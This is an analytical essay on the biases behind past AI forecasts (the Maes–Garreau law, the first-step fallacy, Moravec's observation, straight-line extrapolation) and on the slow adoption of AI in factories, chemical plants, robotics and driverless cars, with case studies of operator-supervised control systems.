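Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking the problem into parts, some of which do give feedback. They also say experts are often better at designing a simple model than at making the forecast themselves. Armstrong and colleagues see Ray Kurzweil as an example, because his extrapolations of computing trends did fairly well by their count, but he graded his own results so generously that he seems to make poor use of feedback. The Biological Anchors model shows the benefit and the limit of the advice. Within five years, reviewers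 could correct its growth rates against data, but nobody has been able to check its guess about how much computation transformative AI needs.

Todd's record also fits the theory, though it is one person's account of his own improvement. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected two mistakes in his early forecasts and that his later ones were more accurate. The superforecasters are harder to explain, because they have had more feedback than almost anyone, yet they did worse than the experts on AI in the 2022 tournament. Most of their feedback had been about geopolitics, and it seems not to have carried over.

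People can often estimate how long hard work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala call these "grind" and "insight". Many forecasters who predict that AI will arrive when computers match the brain assume, without argument, that grind is enough. If AGI needs new ideas, their dates are too early by an amount nobody can estimate. But the distinction may be less sharp than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala's examples of insight were famous open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, a machine produced by very large-scale engineering has solved at least one problem of that sort.

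### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed that people expect AI towards the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

In Armstrong and Sotala's test, only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Chance would give about 10 if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, because 11 of the 61 possible whole-year gaps (18%) fall within five years.

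The law also implies that older people should predict earlier dates, but AI Impacts found almost no relation between people's ages and the dates they gave. A weaker claim may still be true, that people like to predict AI within their lifetimes. This is hard to test, because a 30-year-old who simply thinks AI is 20 years away could give the same date as one who hopes to be rescued by it.

### The first-step fallacy

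The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that AI researchers were treating each early success as a first step towards full intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the idea and called it the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. It is also the first of Mitchell's four fallacies. Her examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and GPT-3, all of which people described as steps towards much more general AI.

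Dreyfus attacked the field in a 1965 RAND Corporation paper that likened AI research to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially for an outsider. He expected the optimism of the time to fade and gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of language and how much unconscious work goes into recognising an object. But he also wrote that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent ones. Computers have since become better than any human at chess and learned to translate.

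Papert (1968), one of the field's leaders, replied at length in a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. It has a section on the empirical and the a priori parts of Dreyfus's theses, which is a useful division. Dreyfus was mostly right about what the programs of 1965 couldn't do and why, but wrong to treat this as a limit on what digital computers could ever do.

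The first-step argument has a similar weakness. It shows that success at one task is poor evidence of progress towards AGI, but not that there has been no progress. To find out, we have to check whether improvement at one task brings improvement at others. Deep Blue could only play chess, but since 2020 the same language models have become better at exams, contest mathematics and programming, which is why forecasts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament all went wrong together. This doesn't prove that the improvement will continue all the way to AGI, but it does make the monkey a worse comparison for language models than it was for Deep Blue.

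### Moravec's observation

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because animals have had a billion years to evolve sensing and movement, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed. People notice the effort of long division but not of seeing a chair, so they misjudge which ability would be harder to build into a machine.

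Mitchell's second fallacy is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth organisers made this mistake, and that it was a reasonable one at the time. Computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do, and nobody had grounds to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. (The IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed, had about nine kilobytes of memory.)

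This explanation is bolder than the others because it implies that forecasts will be too early for physical skills and too late for abstract ones. The 2016 survey fits this well. Researchers expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by 2021 or 2022, but none had done so by 2023. They expected machines to produce publishable theorems in 2066, but AI companies were claiming such theorems in 2026.

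Brooks's record supports the physical half. In 2018 he predicted that before 2026 nobody would demonstrate, even in a laboratory, a robot that could find its way around almost any American home. In July 2026 he still knew of no such demonstration. He writes that the homes in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He is judging his own prediction, but he would be unlikely to miss a working home robot.

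There are exceptions. Chess was supposed to be relatively easy for machines, but Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer champion was still about thirty years too early. Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. She also criticised the AI researcher Andrew Ng for saying in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. His rule works much better for labelling a photograph than for catching a dropped cup. Moravec's observation still seems right about physical skills, but it is no longer a reliable guide to language tasks.

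### Names, tests and bodies

In 1976 McDermott, who later warned about the AI winter, complained that programmers were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then believing the names were accurate. He suggested calling such a part G0034 instead and seeing whether they could still convince anybody that it understood something. He called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics", and believing them is Mitchell's third fallacy.

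She applies the idea to benchmarks. By 2021 the best programs had beaten the human scores on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and journalists reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. But each test covered only a narrow version of the skill in its name, and programs could often find shortcuts. For example, if 80% of the yes-or-no questions containing "never" have the answer "no", a program can get most of them right by answering "no" whenever that word appears, without reading the passage.

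A forecaster who assumes that an AI that does well on a test can also do the job will expect the job to be automated too early. The same assumption can lead forecasters to predict high test scores too late, because someone who thinks a reading test requires real understanding will expect AI to take a long time to do well on it. This could help explain why benchmark scores have risen years ahead of forecasts while the wider economy has hardly changed.

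Forecasters can also discount a test too much. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. One reason was that he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries. If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the gap was much smaller than he thought.

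The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She criticises an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second could probably match the human brain, given the right software. She also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who was sure that hardware makers would close the gap of a few orders of magnitude between artificial networks and the brain. Mitchell replies that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and cites evidence that people build abstract concepts from physical experience.

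If machines need bodies as well as computing power, forecasts based on the brain's computing power should be too early. No evidence that can be checked so far shows this. The known errors in Biological Anchors made its date too late, although they concern growth in computing and algorithms rather than the need for a body. Programs without bodies have also reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Evidence about how people form concepts may not apply to a machine that learns from text written by people who have bodies. Mitchell's argument is more persuasive for physical work such as surgery or plumbing.

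### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks (2017) describes many of these mistakes in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. Two of the seven errors he lists are close to Mitchell's. People see a machine perform one task and assume it has the wider competence a person would have, and they use "suitcase words", such as "learning", that cover many different abilities. Two more errors are crediting future AI with powers so magical that no argument about limits can count against them, and imagining a Hollywood world where one invention arrives and nothing else has changed.

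Another error is expecting new technology to spread quickly. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes Brooks as saying that wide deployment takes "far, far, longer" than people inside or outside the field imagine.

He also warns against trusting exponential growth. Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes his point that an exponential can collapse suddenly when it reaches a physical limit or when there is no longer an economic reason to continue it. He is right, and this will probably happen in AI one day. But the warning has been less useful for the years since 2017, because even the forecasters who extended METR's trend in 2025 expected too little progress.

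The remaining errors go in both directions. The futurist Roy Amara said that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, a saying Brooks discussed in an Econlib interview (2018). Amara's law can fit almost any record unless someone specifies how long the short run is. It also concerns effects rather than abilities. Since 2022, the forecasting panels have mostly made the opposite mistake about AI's abilities, underestimating progress over the next year or two. Most forecasters expected little economic change by now and were right.

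Brooks gives a more useful version of the idea in his later scorecard, where he writes that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change all move at different speeds, and that people confuse them. For example, Dario Amodei's forecast date for AI-written code was close for a company that builds the tools, but badly wrong for everybody else's code.

### Reading growth as a straight line

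Todd says his forecasts were low partly because he thought in percentage points while AI was improving by a steady multiple. He therefore saw a doubling from 2% to 4% as a small step.

Doubling can't be the whole rule, because no score can pass 100%. A better way to compare steps is to use the odds of a correct answer:

> Odds = score ÷ (100% − score)

Going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04. The table applies that step to other starting scores.

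| Starting score | Add two points | Double the score | Multiply the odds by 2.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 52% | 100% | 67% |
| 80% | 82% | Impossible | 89% |

By this measure, FrontierMath's rise from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026 was between four and five steps, although corrections to the test in June may account for part of it. Near the top of a scale, a straight line can instead predict scores that are too high, because each extra point takes a larger change in the odds. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, which is a slightly larger step than going from 2% to 4%. The best model reached only 74.5%. The shape of the curve may not be the only reason for the shortfall, since errors in a test's questions can also hold down the highest scores.

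Revenue has no ceiling, so a straight-line forecast will be too low for as long as revenue keeps growing faster than linearly. Brooks, who had made careful predictions about other SpaceX rockets, admits he did not foresee a similar rise in Falcon 9 flights. The rocket flew 46 times in its first eight years. At that average rate, it would have reached 92 flights after another eight years, but by January 2026 it had reached 582.

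A target can be far away even when progress toward it is exponential. Brooks points out that the largest number factored by a digital quantum computer grew from 4 binary digits in 2001 to 35 in 2024, which means its size doubled 31 times in 23 years. Breaking the shortest codes in common use would require factoring a number with 1,024 binary digits. At the same pace, that is more than 700 years away, though Brooks says 500. A forecaster needs to know both the rate of growth and the distance to the target, and nobody can measure the distance to AGI.

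Correcting for this bias can also go too far. Todd thinks that his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

### Expecting the old pace to return

Todd's second explanation is that he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend since 2024 and the older one. By METR's figures, the time horizon grows about 17-fold a year on the fast trend and 3.6-fold on the older one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time halfway between the two, about 142 days, will expect only about sixfold growth a year.

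Caution was sensible with only a year of unusual data, since many sudden improvements fade. But the forecast should have given separate outcomes for the fast trend continuing and the slow one returning, with a probability for each. Combining them into a single estimate of sixfold growth produced a number that would be wrong in either case. The sceptical view may still prove right, because some analysts expect growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

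Base rates, which measure how often something has happened in the past, can produce a similar error when they come from slow-moving fields. In 2000 an American foundation offered prizes for seven mathematical problems, and by the start of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. One solution in 25 years suggests about a 10% chance that either people or machines will solve another in the next two and a half. That is close to Todd's 7% for AI, although he doesn't say he reached it this way. The base rate was sound when only people worked on the problems.

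Superforecasters may have done badly on AI because they were in the habit of expecting little change. They earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, where the past is usually a good guide and dramatic events usually don't happen. The same habit helped them on climate technology, where the experts expected too much change. It also explains why so many people were right that GDP would not change much by 2026.

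### Treating today's failures as lasting limits

The opposite of the first-step fallacy is to see a machine fail and conclude that its successors will fail too. Dreyfus did this in 1965. More recently, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 seemed to mark a limit of language models, but they beat it within about a year.

Marcus made a longer list of limits in the summer of 2025. He wrote that language models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess, and that they struggled in unfamiliar situations. He saw no evidence that they could outdo scientists or engineers except in menial work like autocomplete for coding. He thought expecting all of these problems to be solved in 24 to 36 months "beggars belief".

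Marcus's deadline runs to the summer of 2028, and he may well be proved right, since only one of the problems on his list has to remain unsolved. But parts of the list already look outdated. A little over a year after he wrote it, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, and Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. Other items look more likely to remain unsolved. Marcus noted that Waymo's driverless cars had yet to face a winter in Buffalo, and sceptics have the better forecasting record on physical problems like this one.

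A list of current failures is good evidence about what AI can do now. It is evidence about 2028 only if there is a reason to expect the failures to last. Marcus's reason is that nobody has a principled solution to them. But developers have sometimes made a failure much rarer without a principled solution.

The table sets the proposed causes against the main kinds of evidence. "Untested" means that the evidence can't separate the cause from its rivals.

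| Cause | Predicted error | Expired predictions | Researcher surveys | Tournaments and panels | Leaders' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives to promise | Too early | Fits, but so would sincere belief | Untested | Little bearing; most errors on AI were too late | Fits self-driving cars; recent errors were small |
| Lack of feedback | Either way, with wide scatter | Fits | Fits well; wording moved HLMI by 17 years | Partly fits; Todd improved with feedback | Untested |
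| Maes–Garreau law | AI at the end of one's own life | Fails; 12 of 55 | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| First-step fallacy | Too early | Fits | Poor fit since 2022 | Poor fit | Untested |
| Moravec's observation | Too early for movement, too late for reasoning | Mixed; the chess forecast was too early | Fits laundry and theorems | Fits the Olympiad | Fits self-driving cars |
| Taking a test for the job | Too early for jobs, too late for scores | Untested | Untested | Fits; scores rose early, GDP barely moved | Fits claims about lines of code |
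| Ignoring the body | Too early | Untested | Fits laundry, not mathematics | Poor fit for mathematics | Fits self-driving cars |
| Trusting exponentials | Too early | Untested | Untested | Poor fit so far | Untested |
| Reading growth as a straight line | Too late, except near a ceiling | Little bearing | Untested | Fits FrontierMath and revenue | Poor fit |
| Expecting the old pace to return | Too late | Little bearing | Untested | Fits Todd's early forecasts | Poor fit |
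| Base rates from slow fields | Too late on AI | Little bearing | Untested | Fits superforecasters on AI | Poor fit |
| Treating failures as limits | Too late | Fits Dreyfus on computers' limits | Possible for mathematics | Possible for the Olympiad | Poor fit; more common among critics |

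## Following AI from the laboratory into factories and plants

People, even specialists, often mistake forecasts of what AI will be able to do for forecasts of how widely people will use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, describes the survey date for full automation of labour (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, although the survey asked only about feasibility.

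The commentator Richard Hanania thinks the prediction that AI would improve very fast has clearly been right, but he treats the prediction that it will transform the world separately, and asks where the growth and job losses are. Factories and chemical plants are a good place to study the gap between AI's progress and its practical effects, because some have run learning systems for years and can measure the results in steam, electricity and output.

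### From a sensor reading to a valve

Much of a modern plant already runs automatically. Simple controllers hold a temperature or a liquid level at a target value, called a setpoint, much as a thermostat does. Engineers usually add AI on top of these controllers. A model takes in sensor readings, predicts the effects of different settings and proposes one. An operator approves it, and the equipment carries it out. A safety system independent of the AI sounds alarms, blocks dangerous actions and can shut the equipment down.

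Plants differ in how much they leave to the operator:

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Proposes a setting | Decides whether to use it and enters it by hand |
| Supervised control | Makes the change after the operator agrees | Approves or rejects each change |
| Closed-loop control | Acts on the equipment directly | Watches, and can switch the AI off |

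The arrangements also differ in how much work they require. If a system proposes a change every five minutes, someone has to consider 288 proposals a day under either of the first two.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain how one such system chooses a setting. It runs the chillers that cool large buildings. Every five minutes it takes in 50 measurements and considers about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicts the energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within limits. The system throws out any combination that it expects to break a limit, then usually picks the one with the lowest score:

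> Score = predicted energy use + α × spread of the networks' predictions

The spread measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and α sets how heavily the system penalises that difference. If α is 1, a setting with a predicted use of 500 kilowatts and a spread of 10 scores 510. The system prefers it to a setting with a predicted use of 480 and a spread of 40, which scores 520. Occasionally the system favours an uncertain setting instead, because trying it produces useful data. The building's own management system then checks the choice and can change it before it takes effect.

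### Google's data centres

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its system had cut the cooling bill at Google's data centres by 40%. The system at first only made recommendations, which staff reviewed and carried out themselves. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the AI now controlled the cooling directly at several sites. The operators had suggested the change. They had learned some new practices from the system but found that following its advice took too much effort and supervision.

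Savings under closed-loop control rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives a higher figure, around 40%, for the advisory system. Gamble and Gao had kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions for safety, accepting smaller savings in return. The two figures may also have different baselines, so they don't show that the operators did better than the AI.

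Google built eight safety mechanisms into the system. For example, it discards low-confidence actions, and the data centre checks each instruction from the cloud against its own limits. Operators can end AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary automatic rules.

Luo and colleagues later ran trials outside Google's own buildings, at a university and at a complex containing shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, a company that supplies building controls. The AI and Trane's existing controller ran the cooling on alternate days, so that both operated in similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

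These savings are well below 30%, although they were measured against a competent industrial controller on neighbouring days, which is a stricter test than a comparison with past performance. The buildings were also harder to run, because demand for cooling changed with the number of people inside and the AI had to manage several chillers. A month of operation at one building gave only about 10,000 training examples. The team reused the core method from the data centres but had to choose the sensor readings carefully, add rules based on engineers' knowledge and make manual adjustments. The algorithm was easy to copy, but the skilled work needed to fit it to each building limits how fast such a system can spread.

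### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, took on a task that conventional controllers could not handle at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi. The plant uses distillation columns to purify butadiene, which the company makes into synthetic rubber. At one column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance by changing the air temperature.

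The AI learned the task by trial and error on a simulator of the plant. Engineers compared its choices with past records and live data, and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The AI got control of the valves only after this review.

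Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI then ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that the products were good enough to ship. People watched but essentially did not have to intervene. The AI operated within fixed limits, and the existing alarms stayed on, as did the interlocks, which prevent equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model had handled temperature changes of about 40°C over the year and changes made to the plant during the shutdown.

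The column used 40% less steam than under manual control. A footnote limits this figure to the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, so it doesn't measure the whole plant's energy use. All of the results come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Still, the AI had been running for over four years when an ENEOS manager described it at Yokogawa's 2026 conference, and ENEOS would have little reason to leave a bad controller on a column for that long.

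Extending the AI beyond this column seems to have been slower. ENEOS's predecessor, JSR, planned in 2022 to extend it to other processes, and ENEOS repeated the aim in 2023, but the 2026 account still describes a single column. In 2021, Yokogawa surveyed 534 decision-makers at manufacturing companies, and 42% expected AI to have a significant effect on plant autonomy within three years. Success with one column does not show that this forecast was right.

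### The operator as a backup

Both projects rely on people to step in if the AI fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest, which tends to be the hardest part, to the operator. The operator also has to monitor a process that almost never goes wrong, and people are poor at watching for rare events. Operators' manual skills fade from lack of use. When the automatic system fails, probably in unusual conditions, the operator needs more skill than before and has had less practice.

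At Yokkaichi, an operator would once have adjusted the valves about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. Someone who has joined since 2022 may never have adjusted them at the real plant. Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular time in manual control or practice on a simulator, and ENEOS already has a simulator. The company is also losing skills because experienced staff are retiring, which is one of its reasons for wanting AI.

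This is less of a problem for Google, because its fallback is another automatic system. ENEOS chose its column because conventional automation could not control it, so switching off the AI presumably means adjusting the valves by hand again.

Human approval doesn't always improve ordinary decisions either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, the combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do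 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, perhaps because people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

Most of these experiments measured average accuracy on short tasks. An operator in a chemical plant is there partly to prevent an accident that may happen once in twenty years, and average accuracy can hide the value of preventing it. The findings are a good reason not to have an operator approve every small adjustment by a controller that is better at the job, but a much weaker reason to deny the operator a stop button.

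### How many firms use AI

The best figures for American factories come from a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that 22.8% of them used any AI as of 2021. Its companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), puts the share at about 8% after adjusting for how heavily each plant relied on AI. The two figures fall to 13% and 2.3% when they include only specific technologies such as machine vision and exclude general uses such as sales forecasting.

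The Census Bureau also regularly surveys firms in all sectors. In autumn 2025, about 10% said they used AI to produce goods or services. By the end of the year the share was about 18%, mainly because the bureau had widened the question to cover any business function. The 2025 figure for all firms is still below the 2021 figure for factories. Size helps explain the gap, since the average plant in the factory survey had about 170 employees, whereas most American firms are very small.

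AI use seems far more common by other measures. Anthropic (2025) cites a finding that 40% of American employees use AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Yet Todd puts the share of work tasks done by AI at only 5.7% at the end of 2025. These numbers could all be right. A large firm employs many people but counts only once in a survey of firms, some employees use AI without telling their managers, and a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. A forecast that "most companies will use AI by 2028" therefore needs to be worded as carefully as a forecast of AGI.

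Plant managers in the 2021 survey gave their reasons for not using AI, or not using it sooner. About 43% named cost, 28% had trouble finding a use for it, 12% lacked expertise, and only about 1% named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. The last figure is surprisingly low given how often people blame regulation for slow adoption, but managers who have found no use for AI have had no reason to check which rules apply to it.

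### Why productivity fell before it rose

Factories that adopted AI often did worse at first. McElheran and colleagues describe a "J-curve", in which performance dips and later climbs above where it started. Their estimates of the dip vary widely depending on the method.

The simplest method compares plants that use more AI with similar plants that use less, allowing for things like size, equipment and management. Plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower productivity. This could understate the harm, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI and would probably have done well anyway.

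To get around this, the economists looked for something that affects whether a plant uses AI but has no other effect on its productivity. They used whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers did not name it used somewhat more AI. From that difference alone, the economists estimated a productivity loss of 44% and a fall in profit of about $11 million, roughly the whole profit of an average plant.

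McElheran and colleagues reported this loss as "around -60 percentage points" in the April 2025 version of their paper. The December version has a coefficient of −0.587 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall of 44% because e^(−0.587) is about 0.56. The two figures appear to be the same result, converted correctly the second time.

The 44% productivity loss applies to the roughly 3% of plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the expertise, many of which had poorly digitised records, so it is not a typical effect of adopting AI. It is also a large extrapolation. Plants whose managers did not report a skills gap had only about 8% higher AI use. If that means 0.08 standard deviations, the estimate is based on a productivity difference of about 5%, which the method scales up about twelve times. The method scales up any flaw in the comparison by the same factor. For example,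 some managers may not have reported a skills gap because they knew too little about AI to notice it, and their plants may already have been less productive.

The economists tested for problems like this. In workshops that make varied products to order, and in firms with just one plant, a manager's answer about expertise did not predict AI use. It had no significant relation to productivity there either, as expected if the answer mattered only through AI. That is reassuring, but the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The economists also used a third method, comparing each of about 55,000 manufacturing firms with its own past from 2012 to 2017, and found a much smaller loss of about 2%.

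The losses seem to come from disruption on the factory floor. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old did worst. They also tended to drop practices such as telling all workers the production targets and reviewing performance with them. The economists estimate that this explains about half of those plants' losses. Bainbridge worried that automation would wear away individual operators' skills, and the same thing seems to have happened here to whole factories.

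Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity. These figures cover only firms that survived. If the dip drove the weakest adopters out of business, the survivors would look better on average even if none of them had improved.

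All of this happened before ChatGPT, and the dip may be smaller for newer tools. Anthropic argues that people have taken up AI quickly because it runs on existing computers and needs no specialised training. That is plausible for an office worker drafting a report, but less so for a production line, where a change at one machine affects the next. "AI isn't plug-and-play", Kristina McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. The dip was smaller in plants that make a few products in a continuous flow. The Yokkaichi column is in such a plant, so its success is a poor guide to how AI would do in a factory that makes different products every day.

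### Assistants and robots in 2025 and 2026

Much of the new AI in industry gives advice. Siemens, for instance, sells an assistant that drafts code for factory controllers from requests in ordinary language, and engineers check the code before running it. Thyssenkrupp's automation business planned to use it worldwide from 2025. A tool like this can save engineers time without directly controlling any equipment, and a firm can stop using it without changing anything else, so it should spread faster than closed-loop control.

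Factory robots are far more common than learning controllers. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million in operation at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year, and more than 600,000 new installations. Most robot arms repeat programmed movements, so these numbers measure automation in general, not AI. But the federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) describes robots that use AI to work independently as increasingly common.

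The rise of chatbots has not yet brought a boom in factory robots. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025), 2% fewer than the record set in 2022. The 2025 total was only about 8% above that record. Annual installations roughly doubled over ten years, while the length of software tasks that AI can do has recently been doubling every few months.

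Factory robots are also spread very unevenly across countries. South Korea has 1,066 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, Germany 469 and the world as a whole 152. China has about 2 million factory robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports that the United States installed 38,000 in 2025 and that carmakers bought over a third of them. Firms in all these countries can buy much the same machines, so most of the difference must come from wages, industries and policy.

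Long-lasting equipment also slows change. At the 2025 installation rate, replacing all 5 million robots with a better kind would take more than eight years, even if the better kind were on sale today and nobody bought anything else.

### Driverless cars and humanoid robots

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers in the cars. In October 2020 it opened a service there to the public with nobody at the wheel. This was about three years later than Brin had forecast, and the service covered only a small part of one city. The delay everywhere else has been much longer.

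Elon Musk's 2019 forecast of over a million self-driving Teslas within a year was further off. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with perhaps one or two dozen cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, by its own count. Brooks hesitates to count them because staff can still advise the cars remotely. Waymo is a real business, but a small part of the market. Its rides came to about 0.15% of Uber's volume in the third quarter of 2025, when Uber handled 3.5 billion rides and deliveries worldwide, or about 38 million a day. Someone who wrote off driverless taxis in 2021, after the carmakers had missed their targets, would have been right about nearly everywhere except a few cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco.

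Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. In July 2024 Musk said Tesla would have useful humanoids working in its own factories in 2025, and he hoped to make them in large numbers for other companies in 2026. The first part of that forecast failed by his own account. In January 2026 he told investors that the robot was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

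Some humanoid robots do paid work. In June 2024 the logistics company GXO agreed to pay for robots made by Agility Robotics at a warehouse in Georgia. Agility said the robots had moved 100,000 containers by November 2025. That is about 200 a day, which a worker could probably move in a morning.

Counterpoint Research estimates that firms and laboratories installed 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, mainly for research and data collection, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*. There were about 38 new conventional factory robots for each humanoid. The International Federation of Robotics argues that to compete, humanoids will have to match conventional industrial machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs. That is harder than doing a job once on video, and humanoids also face the difficulty with physical skills that Moravec noticed.

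The table compares the delays, with the first factory robot arm, the Unimate, as an older case.

| Technology | Demonstration | First regular or paid use | Delay | Spread so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of cooling | 2016, as advice at Google | 2018, closed-loop at Google | 2 years | Several Google sites by 2018; trials at two outside sites by 2022 |
| Learning controller in a chemical plant | January 2022 | March 2023 | 14 months | One column in ENEOS's 2026 account |
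| Driverless taxi | 2007, in a mock town at an American military research agency's contest | October 2020, with no driver | 13 years | Six American metropolitan areas by February 2026 |
| Humanoid in a warehouse | 2023 trial | June 2024 | About a year | 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025, mostly for research |
| Factory robot arm | 1959 prototype | 1961, at General Motors | 2 years | 5 million after 64 years |

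The delays depend on which demonstration one counts from. Honda showed a walking humanoid in 1996, which would make the delay for humanoids 28 years. The cases are also too few and too different to average. But a firm that controls the whole site can put a new machine to regular use within a year or two, whereas a self-driving car has to deal with everyone else on the road. None of the four newer technologies has reached wide use yet, so the length of that last stage is unknown, and quoting only the delay to first use makes adoption look much too fast.

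### Would more capable AI spread faster?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories that swapped a steam engine for a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because firms and regulators will want evidence that takes time to collect.

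Anthropic uses electricity to make the opposite point, that AI is spreading unusually fast. Electricity took over 30 years to reach farms after it had reached cities, and the internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. But these figures only show how many people have tried a technology. Many factories had electric motors long before the motors raised output much, so a technology can spread quickly at first and still affect the economy slowly.

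The RAND review treats the speed of this spread as one of three main points on which forecasters disagree. The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. An AI able to do most engineering work could build the simulator, write the control software, connect the sensors and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If AI also made each of those jobs cheap, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

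The 2021 survey of managers gives this reply some support. The most common obstacles they reported were cost, finding a use for AI and a lack of expertise, and an AI engineer could reduce all three. Anthropic's quick switch to AI-written code is more direct evidence, but the company already had the skills and infrastructure, and mistakes in code are easier to undo than mistakes in producing butadiene.

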